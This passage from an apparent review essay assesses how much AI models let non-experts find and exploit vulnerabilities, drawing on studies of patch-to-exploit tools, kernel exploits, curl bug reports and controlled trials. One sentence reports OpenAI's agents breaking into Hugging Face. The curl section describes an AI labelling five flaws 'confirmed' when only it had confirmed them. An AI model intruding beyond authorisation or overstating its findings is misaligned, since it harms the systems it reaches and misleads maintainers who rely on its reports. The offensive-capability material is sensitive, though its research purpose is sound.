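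In November, Google found a tool built for the kind of work that Anthropic and Epoch AI had measured in their patch studies. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes it as an AI framework designed to analyse security patches and generate exploits. Its existence shows that attackers had begun to turn a series of expert tasks into a repeatable process. Whether this is also an advance in difficulty depends on the exploits the tool can produce. If it worked only on simple web flaws, it would save its owners time, but if it could produce kernel exploits from compiled code, it would replace some of the scarcest specialists in the field. It would have plenty of targets in either case, because more than half of the servers affected by the October flaws were still unpatched on the day of PHP's November release.

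Tom's Hardware reports that in July OpenAI's own agents, rather than criminals, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

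## What skilled people still contribute

Nearly all the successes described so far involved specialists, even when the model wrote the exploit. The specialists chose the software, prepared the test machines or recognised the one useful report among many. This supports a serious argument that models mainly make experts faster. Models do best at tasks whose results can be checked quickly and with certainty, such as crashing a program, and experts turn messier problems into such tasks. Without experts, the same model might work on the wrong code or produce reports that nobody can use. Writing for AISLE in April 2026, Fort similarly argued that the expertise built into the system around the model matters more than the model. He divides the work into scanning a codebase, spotting a flaw, sorting true reports from false ones, patching and, sometimes, building an exploit.

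The V8 and Windows exploits are good evidence that models can do steps that used to need an expert. People often confuse this with the claim that a person without expertise can get an expert's result. To get that result, a beginner would also have to manage every step the model doesn't do, including noticing when the model has gone wrong.

### Choosing where to look

To test how much depends on the model, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the code containing two of the best-known flaws that Mythos Preview found. Each model got a single request and no tools. All eight found the stack overflow in FreeBSD's file server, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, which depends on arithmetic that fails when numbers are very far apart.

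But a person had already picked out the FreeBSD function and explained that its data came from the network. In an online discussion titled *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter compared this to looking for a needle beside a single straw instead of in a haystack. Mythos Preview scanned hundreds of kernel files over several hours before it produced its FreeBSD exploit. Fort acknowledged in his article that choosing the function beforehand was a limit, and argued that a well-designed system would do the selecting.

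The small models' perfect score on FreeBSD is also less impressive than it looks. When Fort gave six of them the corrected function three times each, they still reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. Three of the models called both versions vulnerable every time, so their success on the original code is poor evidence that they understood it. Only GPT-OSS-120b answered correctly in every run.

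AISLE then built a tool that runs small models over a whole codebase without hand-picked excerpts. *System Over Model* reports that the tool repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, as well as new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This is a fair answer to the objection that the code had been selected for the models. For *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent researcher, clearbluejar, ran the tool with two open-weight models on the part of FreeBSD that contains the flaw, about 50 files. Both models seemed to miss it at first. A second run found it, but the real flaw was hard to pick out among the tool's false reports. Automatic selection saved a specialist the work of choosing the code but added work in checking the results.

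Fort's experiments offer less support for the idea that a good system can make up for a weak model in exploit writing. He told the models that the FreeBSD attack needed over 1,000 bytes but had room for only 304, and asked how they would get round this. None proposed Mythos Preview's solution, which was to split the attack across several requests. Some suggested other methods that looked plausible, but Fort didn't test them. He thinks inventive steps like splitting the attack may be where the stronger model really differs.

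Strong models can also need little direction. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports that Searchlight Cyber adapted a prompt OpenAI had published for a maths problem to produce the $25 WordPress exploit. Searchlight Cyber told the model to find a way to run code without logging in, using at most four agents and working for at least six hours. Its staff knew that WordPress was a valuable target and that the model shouldn't stop early, but the task as reported didn't specify where in WordPress to look. In the PHP case, by contrast, Calif based its questions on knowledge of a particular flaw from 2004.

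### Building the test environment and scaffold

Preparation can take more effort than any other part of the work, as it did for Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox and for the teams in DARPA's contest, who spent two years on their systems. But Carlini and colleagues needed little more than an ordinary coding agent and a short prompt. Many programmers could set that up for an open-source program, though far fewer could prepare a Windows kernel for debugging or reproduce a whole browser with its defences on.

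Models have started to do the preparation too. OpenAI's *Patch the planet* describes a test lab that engineers at Trail of Bits built with GPT-5.5-Cyber. The engineers set the goals and refined the prompts, while the model made useful choices about which builds and entry points to test and which suspected flaws to drop. The lab took less than a day to build, and Trail of Bits estimates that the work would have taken at least several weeks by hand. Nobody timed the manual version, and OpenAI published the estimate to promote its own programme. The engineers could also recognise a badly built lab, whereas a beginner might see no crashes and conclude that the program being tested was secure.

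For attacks on simulated networks, money can replace some of the operator's skill. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising an agent's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its results by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular technical knowledge. Anthropic studied real attackers who misused its models and found that the techniques they asked about distinguished the most dangerous people. It expects that the scaffold, the software an attacker builds around the model, will become a better sign of how dangerous the attacker is.

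### Discarding false reports and judging severity

Language models let people without expertise send the curl project convincing vulnerability reports that they couldn't check themselves, so the maintainers had to check them. Curl used to pay rewards for reported vulnerabilities, and about one report in six was accurate. As people began submitting text from language models, this fell to one in 20 or 30, according to The New Stack's *cURL's Daniel Stenberg*. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, writes that curl ended its rewards on February 1 because of the junk reports.

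Stenberg's view of AI reports changed within months. By early April, he described "less slop but lots of reports", many of them really good (quoted in Willison, 2026). daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* says that 15% to 16% of reports were again real vulnerabilities, although nearly all now showed signs of AI. In an informal poll by Stenberg, maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Linux, Firefox, git and Django, described the same trend.

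By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Willison. If 15% of those reports were real vulnerabilities, curl would have 55 or more a year, which roughly fits daily.dev's forecast of nearly 50 CVE entries for curl in 2026. Stenberg praised the quality of the reports but was working longer hours than ever, which worried his wife.

Better models are only one possible reason for the improvement. Ending the rewards removed the incentive to send in guesses, so the people still reporting may have been more skilled or more careful. No one has separated the two effects.

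Models have been weaker at judging how much a flaw matters. Stenberg (2026) reviewed a batch of 45 AI findings about curl and accepted five as vulnerabilities. He classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs, and one as completely wrong because its suggested fix would have introduced the flaw it warned about. He considered the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of curl's other reports that year.

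Mythos Preview's results on curl had the same problem. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes Stenberg's account of a report that listed five vulnerabilities as "confirmed", though it was the AI itself that had confirmed them. Only one of the five held up. By contrast, Anthropic's contractors were within one level of the model's severity rating in 98% of the reports they checked. But the contractors were working for Anthropic, whereas curl's maintainers know what they have promised their users and have stricter requirements than many projects do.

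Memory flaws need less of this expert judgement because a sanitizer can confirm the crash. Carlini and colleagues say that all the Firefox bugs Opus 4.6 reported were genuine, though most were not vulnerabilities. They had no such check for logic flaws, such as a login that an attacker can skip, because the program does nothing that a tool could flag as forbidden. Writing an exploit may be the best way to test how severe a flaw is. They might have assumed from the source code that a stack canary made the FreeBSD overflow harmless, and they learned otherwise only because the model exploited it.

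An attacker benefits from this more than a maintainer does, because a maintainer has to deal with every plausible report, while an attacker can ignore hundreds of false ones as long as one exploit visibly works.

### Making exploits reliable and using them

Models can sometimes make an exploit reliable, as Mythos Preview did with one of its V8 exploits. But most studies don't measure how often a finished exploit works, and only Hacktron, using the PHP exploit, directly tested adapting one to a new target.

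Specialists' contribution is hardest to measure in live attacks. Somebody has to learn which version the victim runs, deliver the exploit without attracting attention and decide when to stop. The automated attacks on Latin American banks suggest that models can do much of the routine work, but the published accounts don't reveal how skilled the attackers were. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that tests now need active defenders because current agents can already beat passive targets. Such tests are expensive, and their results would depend partly on the defenders' skill.

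### Untrained engineers and a hobbyist

The most direct evidence that a person without expertise can get an expert's result comes from Anthropic. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers there with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to search overnight for flaws that would let an attacker run code remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

These engineers had advantages that typical novices lack. They worked for the company that made the model, so they presumably knew how to run it well, and they had colleagues who specialised in exploits. Professional programmers can also compile software, read error messages and tell whether an exploit has run, even without security training. Carlini and colleagues don't name the targets or say how many engineers tried or how many attempts failed, so the successes could have been few and lucky, or regular. The result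 does show that some people could produce such an exploit without the years of specialised training it used to require.

The company's security researchers had a similar but milder experience. They specialize in memory corruption but are not kernel developers, and they spent several days checking and writing up Mythos Preview's two published Linux exploits. They expect their explanation to contain some mistakes, but they are very confident that the exploits work, because running one gives them administrator rights. Unlike a bug report, an exploit can be tested by running it, so a person can use one without fully understanding it.

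Max Justicz's discovery may be a weaker example than it first appears, because he had already found a flaw in the same code. Justicz is the chief technology officer of a robotics start-up and, Fernholz writes, has a hobbyist's interest in security. The earlier flaw was in software that Ubuntu uses, and developers fixed it several years ago. Justicz pointed GPT-5.6 Sol at the code, told it about the old flaw and asked for others "as bad or worse". Two hours later it reported one that could let hackers take control of servers. Justicz called the new flaw extremely convoluted and hard for a person to find. The Debian Project, which maintains the software, has released a fix.

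The model clearly performed a step here that takes expertise. But Justicz already knew that this code had contained a serious flaw, could give the model that flaw as an example, and could judge the answer. A beginner could have typed almost the same request but would not have had the old flaw to include. The two hours also understate the effort, because he spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and tokens to find several exploits.

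Justicz needed less skill to get access to Daybreak Blue than to use it. He joined by uploading a photo of his driving licence. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes this tier as general models with safeguards adjusted for authorised defensive work, such as finding vulnerabilities and checking patches. Justicz says OpenAI has since made the tier less useful for finding flaws.

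### Controlled studies of people using models

Researchers have compared people with and without a model on several security tasks, but none of these studies tests whether people can write exploits for real, protected software. The closest is a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 157 people challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half could use chatbots from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

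The models helped less than one might expect. On the easiest of three attack chains, access to a model raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and five for technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without a model. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. If half the participants were novices, the two novice groups had about 39 people each, so the difference between them has a margin of error of roughly 20 points.

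Among those who finished a challenge, novices with a model were 2.2 times as fast as novices without one, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences weren't significant either. The novices' gains came mostly on the first questions of each chain, which suggests that the model helped them more with getting started than with carrying out an attack. Refusals also limited the model's help, and half the people with a model had at least one request refused.

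The same group at RAND reran the challenges with Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. People had been given up to eight hours. The agents solved every challenge in less than an hour each, for under $20 in total, with prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. However, the researchers operated the agents themselves and occasionally had to deal with a hung process, so the rerun did not test beginners. In one case, an agent saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target.

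The contrast comes partly from newer models and partly from the change from chatbot to agent. A chatbot's user has to understand its advice, type the commands and report what happened, and a beginner can go wrong at each step. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, observed this in a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. They recorded 2,299 messages between an AI assistant and 41 players. The players' vague prompts and missing context often limited results more than the model's reasoning did. Experienced players gave the assistant more technical detail, while weaker ones tended to repeat a request in the hope of a better answer.

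Tang and colleagues also ran 12 combinations of agent and model on the same challenges. The best scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96. Picking the best of 12 slightly overstates the agents' performance, but it seems that a beginner may now do better by letting the agent work alone than by trying to help it. The study wasn't randomised, so it can't measure how much the assistant improved anyone's score.

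Two studies looked more closely at reverse engineering, which exploit developers need for software without source code. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) observed 24 novices and 24 experts for 109 hours analysing two small programs. According to a conference summary of the study, novices with access to a model understood programs twice as fast and reached about the experts' level, while experts gained almost nothing. This is the clearest sign that a model can supply missing skill instead of only adding speed. But the study measured understanding, and a person who understands a program may still be unable to exploit it.

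In *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), Doria, De Rosa and colleagues later gave the same two programs to agents working without human help. Each of nine models made five attempts per program, and a model graded the written answers on seven points. In statistical tests, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 were no more than one point worse than the best human participants on both programs.

People kept returning to functions they had already read, whereas strong agents succeeded by jumping around the program, collecting as much code as they could and rarely looking back. This works only while the code fits in the model's context window. Doria and colleagues checked 4,000 real programs and found that, depending on the group, between 1.9% and 39.1% were too large for a million-token context window, even after decompiling. For these programs, someone or something has to choose which parts to read.
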